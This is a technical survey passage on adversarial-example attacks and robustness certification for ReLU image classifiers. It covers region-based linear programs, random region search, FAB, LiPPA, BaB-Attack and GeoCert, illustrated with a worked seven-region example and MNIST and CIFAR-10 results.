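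At the closest adversarial example, the two scores are equal, so the label depends on how the software breaks ties. Seck and colleagues require the wrong class to score strictly higher. Their program therefore has no closest solution, because valid points can get ever closer to the boundary without reaching it, but this doesn't change the distance. Someone who needs an image that is actually misclassified, say for training, has to go slightly past the boundary. The usual way to do this is to add a margin α, which changes the class condition to w·x′ + β ≥ α. With a margin of 0.4, the ℓ∞ distance in region 110 rises from 1.5 to 1.6.

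A margin also protects against rounding to whole pixel values, which can move each pixel by up to half a step, or 1/510 on the scale from 0 to 1. Within a region, rounding changes class j's lead by at most 1/510 times the sum of the absolute values of w's entries. A margin of that size guarantees that the rounded image is still adversarial if it stays in the region. Requiring whole pixel values in the linear program would make it a mixed-integer program.

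When Bastani and colleagues generated training examples, they set the margin to 3.0 in units of score, which eliminated the rounding problem. They used a margin of 0.15 for the L-BFGS attack, their comparison method, because it found significantly fewer adversarial examples with a large margin. At 0.15, rounding errors affected 8.3% of the examples that L-BFGS found on the MNIST training set.

### Solving the program faster

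Most of a region's inequalities don't affect the solution, so Bastani and colleagues add them only as needed. Their solver starts with only the equations between layers. It solves this reduced program, adds any inequalities the solution violates, and solves again. When a solution violates none, it is also optimal for the full program, because dropping constraints cannot raise the minimum. In the worst case, the solver adds every inequality and solves the full program, so the method always gives the correct answer.

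In the example's seed region under ℓ∞, the first solution would be the seed, at distance 0. It violates only the class condition, x₁ ≥ 3. With that constraint added, the solver might return (3, 3), which violates x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4. Adding those two and solving again gives a valid point at distance 3, without ever including x₁ ≥ −1. On LeNet, adding only violated constraints cut the time per image from over two minutes to about 1.5 seconds.

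A search through many regions can also save time by stopping the solver early. Once the search has found an adversarial example at distance u, a new region matters only if it contains a closer one, so the solver can stop as soon as a lower bound on the distance in that region reaches u. Every linear or convex quadratic program has a dual, whose feasible solutions give lower bounds on the original minimum. The argument that 4e must be at least 6 in region 110 gives such a bound. Suppose that the search has found the point at distance 1.5 and turns to region 111. Every point there satisfies x₁ + x₂ ≥ 4, so 2e is at least 4 and e is at least 2, which rules the region out.

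Croce and colleagues use the dual in this way for ℓ2 in their scaled-up attack. Their solver improves the dual solution by gradient steps, which don't require the full matrices, so it fits on a graphics processor. It is about a thousand times faster than the 2018 version's solver, which relied on the commercial solver Gurobi.

Part of the gain comes from solving the linear program less accurately. The solver stops after 500 steps, and the point it returns may not satisfy every constraint, so the attack runs the network on this point to check the label. If the label is still right, the attack moves farther from the seed in the same direction, as long as the point stays closer than the best example so far. Any adversarial example found this way is real, but it may not be the closest one in its region. This is acceptable for an attack because any real example gives a valid upper bound.

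### One region and one wrong class

Bastani and colleagues solved the program only in the region that contains the seed, and only for one wrong class, the one with the second-highest score at the seed. They describe this as a convex restriction. It shrinks the set of permitted points, so its minimum may be too large, whereas a relaxation enlarges the set and its minimum may be too small. In the example, their method would give an ℓ∞ distance of 3, twice the true value.

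"Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints" summarises a network's robustness with two numbers. The adversarial frequency is the share of inputs that have an adversarial example within a given radius, and the adversarial severity is the average distance from those inputs to their closest adversarial example. A low severity is bad because it means that the adversarial examples are close to the inputs. The paper uses a radius of 20 steps for both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

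On LeNet, the linear program's figure was 7.15%, more than five times the L-BFGS attack's 1.32%, and both methods took about the same time per image. On this network, the linear program did better with an exact search of one region than the L-BFGS attack did with an approximate search of the whole input space.

The severity figures add to the earlier evidence that fine-tuning on L-BFGS examples overfits to that attack. After two rounds of this training, L-BFGS found fewer adversarial examples, but their average distance had fallen from 11.9 steps to 10.9. Fine-tuning on the linear program's examples had most of its effect in the first round, which lowered the frequency measured with the program to 5.40%. After two rounds, ordinary accuracy had risen from 99.08% to 99.23%.

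Bastani and colleagues also tested a much larger network, a 23-layer "network-in-network" that classified 91.31% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly. Each image took 10 to 15 seconds on an eight-core processor. The adversarial frequency was 61.5%, and the average distance of the examples found was only 2.82 steps out of 255. This frequency is also a lower bound, because the program left out other regions and other classes. One round of fine-tuning on these examples helped little. The frequency fell to 59.6% and the average distance rose to 3.88 steps, while accuracy dropped to 90.35%. Bastani and colleagues concluded that such networks needed new techniques.

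### When one region settles the matter

Solving the linear program for one region gives an upper bound on the minimal adversarial distance. The same region also gives a lower bound, which sometimes equals the upper bound. Calculating the lower bound requires only the formula for the distance from a point to a hyperplane.

Take the hyperplane of all points y with w·y + β = 0. Its ℓp distance from the seed x is

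|w·x + β| / ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm in the denominator is called the dual norm. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are dual to each other, and ℓ2 is its own dual. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) derives the formula from Hölder's inequality, which states that |w·δ| is at most ‖w‖_q‖δ‖_p for any change δ. To reach the hyperplane, δ must satisfy w·δ = −(w·x + β), so ‖δ‖_p is at least |w·x + β| / ‖w‖_q. Some δ always attains this value. Under ℓ∞, this δ changes every input by the same amount, under ℓ1 it changes only an input with the largest weight, and under ℓ2 it is perpendicular to the hyperplane.

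Two distances follow from the seed's own affine maps:

- The facet distance is the smallest value, over all hidden neurons, of the absolute input to the neuron at the seed divided by the dual norm of its row in Vₖ.
- The boundary distance is the smallest value, over all wrong classes, of the right class's lead at the seed divided by the dual norm of w.

The first formula measures the distance to entire hyperplanes, although a facet is only part of one. It still gives the distance to the region's boundary because the seed lies inside the region. The straight path from the seed to the nearest hyperplane can't cross any other hyperplane first, so it ends on that boundary. Jordan and colleagues note that projecting onto the hyperplanes is therefore enough for a single polytope.

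The ball around the seed whose radius is the facet distance lies entirely in the region, so the affine formula holds throughout it. If the boundary distance is no larger than the facet distance, the nearest tie according to the formula is a real tie and no closer one exists, so the boundary distance is the exact minimal adversarial distance. If the facet distance is smaller, the network can't change its label anywhere inside the ball, so the facet distance is a lower bound. Either way, the smaller of the two distances is a certificate. Singla and Feizi published the same bound for ℓ2 in 2019 under the name "simplex certificate".

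At the example's seed, the three neurons have inputs 1, −1 and −4. Under ℓ∞, the dual norms of their rows are 1, 1 and 2, so the distances to their boundaries are 1, 1 and 2, and the nearest facet is at distance 1. The decision boundary of this region is at distance 3. The closest adversarial example is therefore at least 1 away, and the program's solution gives an upper bound of 3. One region can't narrow this range further. From the input (2.5, 0), the decision boundary is 0.5 away and the nearest facet is 0.75 away, so 0.5 is the exact distance to the closest adversarial example.

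Pixel limits can only increase these distances, and including them makes the certificate stronger. For two pixels with values (0, 0.5) and the hyperplane 4x₂ − 3x₁ = 3, the formula gives an ℓ2 distance of 0.2, but the nearest point has a negative first pixel. The nearest valid point is (0, 0.75), at distance 0.25. With the limits, the distance has no closed formula, but a search over a single number finds it. Croce and colleagues avoid most of these searches. They sort the hyperplanes by ordinary distance, compute the limited distances in that order, and stop once the smallest limited distance found so far is below the next ordinary distance. Including the limits raised their lower bounds by 20% on average.

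The certificate is fast to compute. For a network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons trained on CIFAR-10, Singla and Feizi computed it in 0.04 seconds, whereas three earlier certificates took 13 to 21 seconds according to the papers that introduced them. But the bound can be weak. On one fully connected MNIST network, Croce and colleagues obtained an average ℓ2 lower bound of 0.22, while a relaxation method by Wong and Kolter certified 0.69.

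The certificate is weak because each neuron contributes a hyperplane, and with a thousand neurons, one hyperplane is likely to pass close to the seed. The region may still extend far in other directions, so the program can find adversarial examples much farther away than the nearest facet. The certificate therefore rarely gives the exact distance in ordinary networks. Croce and colleagues tested normally trained networks on MNIST, pictures of clothing and German traffic signs. Under ℓ2, the certificate gave the exact distance for at most 1.12% of test images, and for none on the convolutional networks. Training that enlarges the regions raised the share to 99.97% on one fully connected traffic-sign network, but it stayed at 0.20% on the corresponding MNIST network.

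## How do attacks choose which region to try next?

Solving the linear program for one region gives the closest adversarial example in that region, but another region may contain a closer one. An attack can practically solve at most a few thousand of these programs per image, and a network of useful size has far more regions than that. The attack's success therefore depends on how it chooses which regions to search.

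### Why stepping next door fails

An attack could follow the decision boundary from one region into the next. It would solve the linear program in the seed's region, cross the facet on which the solution lies, solve the program on the other side, and repeat as long as the solution's distance from the seed keeps falling.

Croce and Hein considered this plan and rejected it, because the solution usually lies on several facets at once. This happens even in the seven-region network. In region 101, the closest point to the seed under ℓ2 is (3, 1), a corner where the lines x₂ = 1 and x₁ + x₂ = 4 cross. Regions 100, 110 and 111 also meet there, so the attack would have three regions to choose from. Each facet through the solution corresponds to a neuron that could be on or off, so k facets allow up to 2ᵏ patterns. With twenty, about a million regions could meet at a single point. Gaines and Bi's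 bound on the average number of neighbours doesn't help, because it covers only regions that share a whole facet.

An attack that accepts only improvements might get stuck even if it could check all these regions, because every one of them might give a worse solution. In the example, such an attack would get stuck at (3, 0) under ℓ2. This point is the closest tie in the seed's region, at distance 3. Following the boundary upwards from there first increases the distance, to 3.16 at the corner (3, 1). The boundary then turns towards the closest adversarial example, (0.6, 1.8), at distance 1.90.

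### A random search

Croce and Hein therefore choose regions by drawing random points. For each point, their attack runs the network to get the activation pattern, which identifies the region, and solves that region's quadratic program once for each wrong class it considers. The point's own label doesn't matter. Suppose the attack has found (3, 0) in the example and now draws (1, 1.5). The network labels this point A, so it isn't adversarial, but it lies in region 110, whose program returns (0.6, 1.8).

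The search starts from an adversarial example found by DeepFool. This example usually lies some way past the decision boundary, so a binary search along the line back to the seed finds a closer point where the scores tie. If DeepFool fails, the attack searches the line from the seed to the origin, which for an image is solid black. The attack then solves the linear program in the seed's region and keeps whichever point is closer to the seed.

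Three rounds of random search follow, during which the attack maintains a collection of ten good solutions:

- **Exploration.** The attack draws ten random points around each of the ten solutions and solves the programs of their regions. A new solution replaces the worst one in the collection if it is closer to the seed than that one and less than 1.5 times as far away as the best. The attack does all this five times per round.
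- **Local search.** The attack draws ten more points around the best solution only.

If the best distance so far is u, the points lie within u of their centres in the first round, within u/2 in the second and within u/3 in the third. Keeping some inferior solutions lets the search escape traps like (3, 0). A full run draws 1,531 points, and the attack skips any region it has already tried.

The attack draws each point's direction and its distance from the centre uniformly. If it drew points uniformly from the whole ball instead, almost all of them would be near the surface, because that is where most of a ball's volume lies in high dimensions. With MNIST's 784 pixels, 99.96% of the points would lie in the outermost 1% of the radius, and the search would hardly ever try anything close to a good solution.

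Random points also land more often in large regions. Croce and Hein consider this an advantage, because the same number of linear programs then covers more of the input space. But the search will probably miss a closest example that lies in a very small region.

### How well the random search did

On the two small MNIST networks for which Croce and Hein could compute exact answers, the random search found the closest adversarial example for all 50 test images. It took about 2 seconds per image on the network with 50 hidden neurons and less than half a second on the one with 65. Croce and Hein's own code for the exact mixed-integer program took more than 1,000 seconds per image, though they say a better implementation may be possible. Unlike the search, that program proves that its answer is the minimum, and this proof was needed to confirm that the search had succeeded.

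For larger networks they had no exact answers, so they compared the search with the Carlini-Wagner attack. They trained 18 networks with one, five or ten hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each, on MNIST, German traffic signs and CIFAR-10, with and without adversarial training. On 16 of the 18, the Carlini-Wagner examples were on average 1.3% to 9.0% farther from the original inputs than the examples the search found.

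The other two were both ten-layer MNIST networks, on which the Carlini-Wagner examples were closer by 1.1% and 0.3%. The paper's abstract reports an improvement in "all except one" of the experiments because Croce and Hein count only the network with the 1.1% difference as an exception. On the other network, the Carlini-Wagner attack found no adversarial example for 61 of the 500 images, and the average excludes those images, which favors that attack.

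On a single image, either attack could find a much closer adversarial example than the other. For one image on a ten-layer MNIST network, the Carlini-Wagner example was 27% as far from the image as the one the region search had found. For one traffic sign, the Carlini-Wagner example was five times as far away as the region search's.

The search had not converged. On the one-layer MNIST network with adversarial training, Croce and Hein took the 79 images for which the Carlini-Wagner distance was less than 95% of the distance their search found. They restarted the search from its own results, for seven runs in total. The Carlini-Wagner distance was on average 86.5% of theirs before the restarts and 93.0% after, and the search ended with a closer example than Carlini-Wagner on 24 of the images. The sixth run brought the second-largest average improvement, so more time would probably have produced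 still closer examples.

### Scaling the search up

The 2018 attack handled only fully connected networks, with up to about 10,000 neurons. The 2019 version by Croce and colleagues also handles convolutional and residual networks (those with skip connections), mainly because its solver is faster. It also chooses regions differently.

The attack no longer needs DeepFool to find starting points. For each of the wrong classes with the highest scores at the seed, it finds the nearest training image that the network correctly assigns to that class. A binary search along the line from this image to the seed then gives a starting point near the decision boundary. Croce and colleagues used five starting points for MNIST, 15 for traffic signs and either three or five for CIFAR-10, depending on the network.

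From each starting point, the attack tries 400 or 500 random points close to the best solution so far. Because the decision boundary is continuous, a boundary point usually has others nearby that are slightly closer to the seed. The distance from the best solution to the new point is u·Xᵞ, where u is the best distance so far, X is a random number between 0 and 1, and γ is 6 or 9. With γ = 6, half of the points lie within u/64 of the best solution. The attack favours directions that lead towards the seed but also tries others, because using only those directions made the worst results slightly worse in a test on MNIST.

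The most striking result concerns an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist ℓ∞ changes. Croce and colleagues attacked it under ℓ2 instead, on 500 test images. The table shows the percentage of images that remained correctly classified under each attack, which is an upper bound on the robust accuracy:

| ℓ2 radius | Projected gradient descent, 10,000 restarts | Carlini-Wagner, 100,000 iterations | Region search |
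|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 87.8 | 88.8 | 73.6 |
| 1.5 | 74.8 | 77.6 | 25.8 |
| 2.0 | 53.6 | 64.4 | 3.2 |
| 2.5 | 24.8 | 53.8 | 0.4 |
| 3.0 | 6.4 | 46.8 | 0.0 |

In an earlier study, none of the 11 attacks tried had fooled the network on 35% of images at a radius of 1.5. Most of that apparent robustness under ℓ2 was not real. The result does not apply to the network's robustness under ℓ∞, the norm it was trained for.

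Networks trained for provable robustness under ℓ∞ also appeared more robust under ℓ2 than they were. On one such MNIST network, the region search lowered the measured robust accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 2 from 27.0% to 4.8%.

It gained less on other datasets. On traffic signs it matched or beat every competitor at all 15 combinations of network and radius, but its lead was never more than 4.2 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 the Carlini-Wagner attack was slightly better on average. Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples for those networks are so close to the images that even weak attacks find nearly the best ones.

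The region search trailed another attack by the most on an MNIST network trained against ℓ2 changes. At a radius of 2.5, it left 41.6% of images correctly classified, while projected gradient descent left 36.6%. Every competing attack was at least 50 points behind the best result in some setting. This is the best argument for including a region search in an evaluation, because although it rarely wins by much, it fails in different settings from gradient attacks.

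The largest network was a residual network for CIFAR-10 with 2,883,593 neurons. Croce and colleagues first had to replace a step that rescaled each image by its own statistics, because that step isn't affine. On 100 images, the results of the region search and projected gradient descent with 1,000 restarts differed by at most 3 points.

The search is slow. On a CIFAR-10 network with about 375,000 neurons, it took 150 hours for 500 images on one graphics processor, or 18 minutes per image. The Carlini-Wagner attack took 55 hours. Projected gradient descent took 18 hours per radius, or 90 hours for the five radii tested. DeepFool, the weakest of the attacks, finished in less than a minute.

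### Dropping the region's inequalities

Two of the same researchers, Croce and Hein (2019), soon introduced FAB, an attack that needs less computation, in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. At each point, FAB computes the current region's affine formula but ignores the inequalities that define the region's boundaries. It then only has to find the closest point on a single hyperplane within the pixel limits, which takes little more than sorting the pixels. That point may lie in another region, where the formula is wrong, so FAB computes a new formula there and continues.

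DeepFool works in much the same way, but it stops at the first adversarial example and does nothing to stay near the seed. FAB finds the point on the hyperplane closest to the current point and the one closest to the seed, then moves to a weighted average of the two. Whenever the label changes, it moves 10% of the way back towards the seed and continues. FAB can still get trapped. In the seven-region network, the seed's formula leads it to (3, 0), and it needs a random restart in a better region, such as 110, to find anything closer.

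Croce and Hein compared the attacks under ℓ2 on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, at five radii each. With 100 restarts, FAB lowered the average robust accuracy to 35.57%, while the region search lowered it to 36.97%. Projected gradient descent and the Carlini-Wagner attack left it at about 45%. FAB needed only ten restarts to beat the region search, which took about 1.2 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. Croce and Hein left the region search out of a further test on networks that classify larger photographs because it "hardly scales" to them. In these tests, solving each region's linear program gave no advantage over FAB, a good approximate method that could take many more steps.

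### Following gradients to the next region

Seck and colleagues combined the two approaches in their Linear Program Powered Attack (LiPPA), which uses gradients to choose a region and a linear program to search it. They tested the attack on MNIST under the ℓ∞ norm.

LiPPA first solves the linear program in the seed's region, which is essentially the program that Bastani and colleagues solved in 2016. From the solution, it takes small gradient steps until the activation pattern changes, then solves the linear program in the new region and repeats the process. Many regions may meet at a solution, and the gradient determines which one LiPPA tries next. LiPPA stops when it finds an adversarial example within the chosen radius, when it runs out of time or steps, or when 50 gradient steps fail to reach a new region.

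Seck and colleagues compared LiPPA's results with published bounds on the robust test error. In the table, "certified" training minimises a provable upper bound on the error, and "region" training enlarges the regions around the training images. Figures marked with an asterisk are for the full test set of 10,000 images, and the others, including LiPPA's, are for the first 1,000.

| Hidden layers | Training | Radius | Earlier lower bound (%) | LiPPA (%) | Upper bound (%) |
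|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of 100 neurons | Normal | 0.05 | 53.37* | 63.30 | 94.04* |
| One of 1,024 | Normal | 0.1 | 93 | 94.3 | 100 |
| Two of 100 | Adversarial | 0.1 | 16.25* | 20.40 | 34.3* |
| One of 1,024 | Adversarial | 0.1 | 10 | 11.90 | 99 |
| Convolutional | Adversarial | 0.1 | 3 | 4.50 | 100 |
| Two of 100 | Certified | 0.2 | 36.33* | 38.3 | 36.33* |
| One of 1,024 | Region | 0.1 | 22.5 | 21.30 | 24.9 |
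| Convolutional | Region | 0.1 | 6 | 5.80 | 6 |
| One of 1,024 | Region and adversarial | 0.1 | 14 | 13.40 | 14.1 |
| Convolutional | Region and adversarial | 0.1 | 3.6 | 3.20 | 3.6 |

The largest gain is in the first row, where LiPPA raised the lower bound from 53.37% to 63.30%. The earlier bound came from projected gradient descent and a mixed-integer solver with a one-hour time limit. But it covers ten times as many images as LiPPA's, and the choice of images affects the bound. In the sixth row, LiPPA's lower bound of 38.3% is above the exact value of 36.33%, which would be impossible on the same images. The first 1,000 images must be harder for that network than the full test set.

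If those 1,000 images were a random sample, chance would typically shift the figure in the first row by about 1.6 points, which is too little to explain a gain of 10 points. The gain of 4 points in the third row is less certain, because a difference like the one in the sixth row could account for half of it.

On all four networks with region training, LiPPA did worse than the earlier bounds, which combined projected gradient descent, both versions of the randomised region search and a mixed-integer solver limited to two minutes. The lower and upper bounds agree on the two convolutional networks, so the robust error is known exactly there. LiPPA missed about two vulnerable images in 1,000 on one and four on the other.

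LiPPA's successful searches took between 0.25 and 2.45 seconds on average, depending on the network, and its failed ones took between 16 and 37 seconds. (The published table of times lists one network twice with different figures, so one of the labels must be wrong.) Because successful searches are so short, Seck and colleagues recommend a time limit. A search that has already run for ten seconds will probably fail, although the image may still have an adversarial example within the radius.

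### Choosing neurons instead of points

All the attacks described so far choose a point and use whatever region it lies in. *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces BaB-Attack, which searches the activation patterns directly. It looks for any adversarial example within a fixed radius and doesn't try to minimise the distance.

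BaB-Attack starts with no neuron's state fixed. It splits the problem in two by requiring one neuron to be on in one half and off in the other, then splits each half again with another neuron. This builds a tree in which each branch fixes one more neuron and each leaf is a complete pattern. For each partial pattern, a verification program called α,β-CROWN computes a lower bound on the correct class's lead. If this bound is positive, the attack can discard every region with that partial pattern.

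In the seven-region network, suppose the ℓ∞ radius is 2 and the second neuron is off. Class A then leads by at least 1 everywhere within the radius, so a tight enough bound rules out regions 100, 000 and 101 together.

BaB-Attack tries to get deep into the tree quickly, because an attack needs only one adversarial leaf, whereas a verifier has to deal with every branch. It splits several neurons at a time and bounds thousands of partial patterns in parallel on a graphics processor. It then randomly selects which patterns to continue with, favouring those with the most negative bounds. For the most promising ones, it uses a mixed-integer solver to search over the neurons that are still free.

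BaB-Attack also uses near misses, which are inputs within the radius that the network still classifies correctly, but only by a small margin. Ordinary gradient attacks supply a pool of them. If a neuron has the same state for nearly all of the pool, BaB-Attack may fix that state in advance. It also searches around individual near misses. It takes the full pattern of one, frees the neurons whose states vary across the pool, and has the solver find the best states for these. One such program covers all the regions that the free neurons can produce, so the attack doesn't have to pick a region beforehand.

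Zhang and colleagues tested BaB-Attack on 3,200 images across six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Neither AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, nor projected gradient descent with 500 restarts had found an adversarial example for any of these images, and α,β-CROWN had not been able to prove them safe. With the same limit of one hour, BaB-Attack found adversarial examples for 88 images and a general mixed-integer solver found them for 56. BaB-Attack's successes took 36 to 167 seconds on average, depending on the network, compared with 66 to 2,210 seconds for the solver. FAB found no adversarial examples, even with more steps than usual.

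Searching around near misses contributed the most. On the harder of the two MNIST networks, the tree search succeeded on 4 images when it chose branches at random and on 6 when it used the verifier's bounds to choose them. Adding the search around near misses raised the number of successes to 31.

BaB-Attack takes minutes, while a gradient attack takes seconds. Zhang and colleagues don't intend it for large vision models, and they suggest running faster attacks first and using BaB-Attack only on inputs where those attacks fail. They have also built it into α,β-CROWN.

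More recent work on these trees comes mainly from verification. The order of the search matters there too, because a verifier can stop as soon as it finds an adversarial example. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) and *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) propose new ways to order the search. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses the same kind of tree, and its verifier still uses a heuristic to pick the next neuron to split.

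*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) addresses a related problem in control engineering. A barrier certificate is a function whose zero level separates a system's safe states from its unsafe ones, and here a ReLU network computes it. To find a first region that the zero level crosses, the method draws random points until two of them have values of opposite sign. It then puts a box around these points, works out which neurons could switch inside it, and tests every combination of their states. Testing every combination avoids the guesswork of random sampling, but the number of combinations doubles with each neuron that could switch, so the box has to be small.

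### When an attack finds nothing

None of the attacks described here can show that an image is safe. Croce and Hein's search stops after 1,531 points, however many regions remain. LiPPA stops when its gradient steps stay in one region, even if there are better regions in other directions. BaB-Attack proves that some branches contain no adversarial example, but it also discards others without proving anything about them. After all the attacks and the verifier had run, more than 3,100 of the 3,200 hard images were still undecided.

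In theory, BaB-Attack could go back to the branches it skipped and, given enough time, either find an adversarial example or rule out every region within the radius. Zhang and colleagues point out that, with so many neurons, this would often take too much time and memory.

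## How can a search through regions prove that no closer example exists?

To prove that an adversarial example is the closest one, a search has to rule out every region that comes nearer to the seed than the example does, but it can ignore the others. GeoCert, which Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids missing a nearer region by working outwards from the seed and always crossing the nearest facet it has not yet crossed.

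### Crossing the nearest facet first

GeoCert stores facets and pieces of the decision boundary in a priority queue, a list from which it always takes the item with the smallest value. Here, the value is the item's distance from the seed. The search has four steps:

1. Open the seed's region. Add its facets to the queue, along with any piece of the decision boundary inside it.
2. Take the nearest item from the queue.
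3. If the item is a facet, open the region on the other side, unless it is already open. Add that region's facets and boundary pieces to the queue and return to step 2.
4. If the item is a piece of the decision boundary, stop. Its distance is the minimal adversarial distance.

Computing the distance to each facet requires the same program as for a single region, except that the neuron that switches at the facet must have an input of exactly 0, which turns its inequality into an equation.

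Here is the search on the seven-region network, from the seed (0, 0) and under ℓ∞:

| Item taken | Distance | Region opened | Added to the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 100 | Facets to 000 at 1, to 110 at 1 and to 101 at 3; boundary at 3 |
| Facet from 100 to 000 | 1 | 000 | Facet to 010 at 1 |
| Facet from 100 to 110 | 1 | 110 | Facets to 010 at 1 and to 111 at 2; boundary at 1.5 |
| Facet from 000 to 010 | 1 | 010 | Facet to 011 at 5; boundary at 2.33 |
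| Facet from 110 to 010 | 1 | None, already open | Nothing |
| Boundary in 110 | 1.5 | None, search stops | Nothing |

The search opens four of the seven regions and stops at 1.5, the correct distance. The nearest facet left in the queue leads to region 111 and is 2 away, so every point outside the opened regions is at least 2 away.

The facet between regions 100 and 101 shows why GeoCert solves a program for each facet instead of using the formula for the distance to a hyperplane. This facet lies on the line x₁ + x₂ = 4, whose closest point to the seed is (2, 2), at distance 2. But region 100 ends at x₂ = 1, so the facet includes only the part of the line from (3, 1) onwards, and its distance from the seed is 3. The hyperplane formula may give only a lower bound for any facet other than a region's nearest.

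### Why the first boundary is the closest

Suppose GeoCert stops at a boundary piece at distance d, but a closer adversarial example p exists. Every point on the straight line from the seed to p is less than d from the seed. If the whole line lies in open regions, the scores must tie somewhere along it, so the queue contains a boundary piece closer than d. If the line leaves the open regions, it leaves through a facet that GeoCert has not crossed, and this facet is in the queue at a distance below d. In both cases GeoCert would have taken the closer item first, so p can't exist.

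The second case assumes that the edge of the open area consists of whole facets, all in the queue, so the proof needs the regions to form a polyhedral complex. If regions met like bricks in a wall, one facet could border two regions on its far side. Crossing it would open only one of them, and the search could miss the other.

The line may also leave a region through a corner. For example, the line from (0, 0) to (−2, 2) passes directly from region 100 into region 010 at (−1, 1), although the two regions share no facet. The argument still holds because the corner belongs to the facets that lead to regions 000 and 110, and both are in the queue at distance 1.

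Jordan and colleagues also show that an arbitrary collection of convex pieces can have a boundary with too many parts to list. In their example, a union of k slabs, each with only two flat sides, the number of convex boundary parts grows like kⁿ⁻¹ in n dimensions, and MNIST images have 784 dimensions, one per pixel. In a polyhedral complex, by contrast, the number of boundary parts is at most the total number of inequalities that define the regions.

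### Lower bounds from an unfinished search

Whenever GeoCert takes an item at distance d from the queue, it has proved that no adversarial example is closer than d. This lower bound is valid even if the search stops early, and it never falls as the search continues. The distance to the nearest boundary piece in the queue is an upper bound. In the example, once region 110 is open, the distance to the closest adversarial example must be between 1 and 1.5.

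An upper bound also makes the search faster, because the search can skip facets farther away than a known adversarial example. GeoCert gets its first upper bound from a quick attack that runs projected gradient descent from several random points, then moves each adversarial example it finds back towards the seed by binary search.

Suppose this attack finds the point (1.5, 1.5) in the example. Then only inputs with both coordinates between −1.5 and 1.5 matter, so x₁ + x₂ can't exceed 3. The third neuron is therefore stable, meaning it is always off for these inputs, and GeoCert can discard every facet on the line x₁ + x₂ = 4 without solving a linear program.

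A further improvement uses the size of the right class's lead. If the lead can fall by at most L per unit of distance, then a point where the right class leads by g is at least g/L away from the decision boundary. The number L is a Lipschitz constant of the lead. GeoCert can order its queue by the smallest value that

‖y − x‖ + g(y)/L

takes over the points y of a facet where the right class still leads. With several wrong classes, each has its own g and L, and the smallest ratio counts. On the decision boundary g is 0, so the value there is the ordinary distance. Along a straight line away from the seed, the first term rises by 1 per unit of distance and the second falls by at most 1, so the sum never decreases. The proof of correctness needs only this property.

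In the example, the lead falls fastest in region 110, where it is 6 − x₁ − 3x₂. Raising both inputs by 1 lowers it by 4, so L = 4 under ℓ∞. The lead at the seed is 3, which gives a lower bound of 3/4 = 0.75 before the search crosses any facet. The facet to region 000 now has the value 1 + 4/4 = 2, because A leads by 4 there. The facet to 110 has the value 1 + 2/4 = 1.5, at the point (1, 1), where A leads by 2. GeoCert crosses the facet to 110 first, finds the boundary at distance 1.5 and stops. It has opened two regions instead of four.

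Jordan and colleagues tested the Lipschitz term on 50 MNIST images per network. For a network with 40 hidden neurons that recognised all ten digits, it reduced the average number of regions searched from 90.3 to 27.5. For a network of the same size that only had to tell 1 from 7, the average fell from 25.6 to 15.3. The drawback is that each facet now needs one linear program per wrong class.

### GeoCert against the mixed-integer program

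The main alternative for computing exact distances is a mixed-integer program that covers all regions at once. Jordan and colleagues compared the two on 128 MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7. Their table also includes Fast-Lip, a quick certificate:

| Hidden neurons per layer | Norm | Fast-Lip's bound | Exact distance | GeoCert (s) | Mixed-integer program (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 50, 10 | ℓ∞ | 0.136 | 0.191 | 1.30 | 0.95 |
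| 20, 20 | ℓ∞ | 0.132 | 0.187 | 4.03 | 0.69 |
| 10, 50, 10 | ℓ2 | 1.289 | 1.555 | 4.79 | 4.03 |
| 20, 20 | ℓ2 | 1.319 | 1.607 | 21.85 | 5.83 |

The two exact methods gave the same average distances, and the mixed-integer program was faster every time. Fast-Lip took about a hundredth of a second and gave values between 71% and 83% of the true distance.

When neither method had time to finish, GeoCert proved a larger lower bound than the mixed-integer program on every image tested. The test used a network with three layers of 20 neurons and a limit of 300 seconds per image. For the five images that Jordan and colleagues list, GeoCert's bounds were 2.25, 1.36, 1.62, 2.50 and 2.40, and the mixed-integer program's were 2, 1, 1, 2 and 2.

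The mixed-integer bounds are round numbers because Jordan and colleagues tested that method only at the radii 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on. It might have proved a bound of 2.2 for the first image if they had tested that radius, so the comparison exaggerates GeoCert's lead. GeoCert still has an advantage, since its bound rises continuously and it never has to start again for a new radius. It also beat Fast-Lip on all five images, though by only 3% on the second.

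### Searching layer by layer

GeoCert does not take into account whether a facet comes from an early or a late layer. LayerCert, by Lim and colleagues, does this by working down from parent regions, which fix the states of only the first few layers.

LayerCert's queue contains parent regions as well as complete ones, in which every layer's state is fixed. When it removes a parent region, it adds the child region that contains the parent's closest point to the seed, so the child is exactly as far from the seed as its parent. When it removes a complete region, it searches it for the decision boundary and updates the best distance found so far. In both cases it also adds the neighbours across facets that belong to the region's last fixed layer. The search ends when the next region's distance from the seed is at least the best distance found.

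Suppose again that the example has a second hidden layer with one neuron, whose input is A − B. The neuron's cut divides region 110 into two parts and divides the edge between 110 and 010 at the point (−1, 7/3). A GeoCert search that opened both parts of the region would compute a distance for each part of the edge, while LayerCert computes one distance for the whole edge, because the edge comes from the first layer. LayerCert's linear program is also smaller, since it includes only the first layer's inequalities.

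LayerCert also computes only one distance per region. In the search above, GeoCert computed the distance to region 010 twice, once from 000 and once from 110. One computation is enough because, when the search enters a region from one that is at least as close to the seed, the new region's closest point can be found on the facet they share. In Lim and colleagues' tests, most of the gain came from the layered search, and only a small part came from computing fewer distances.

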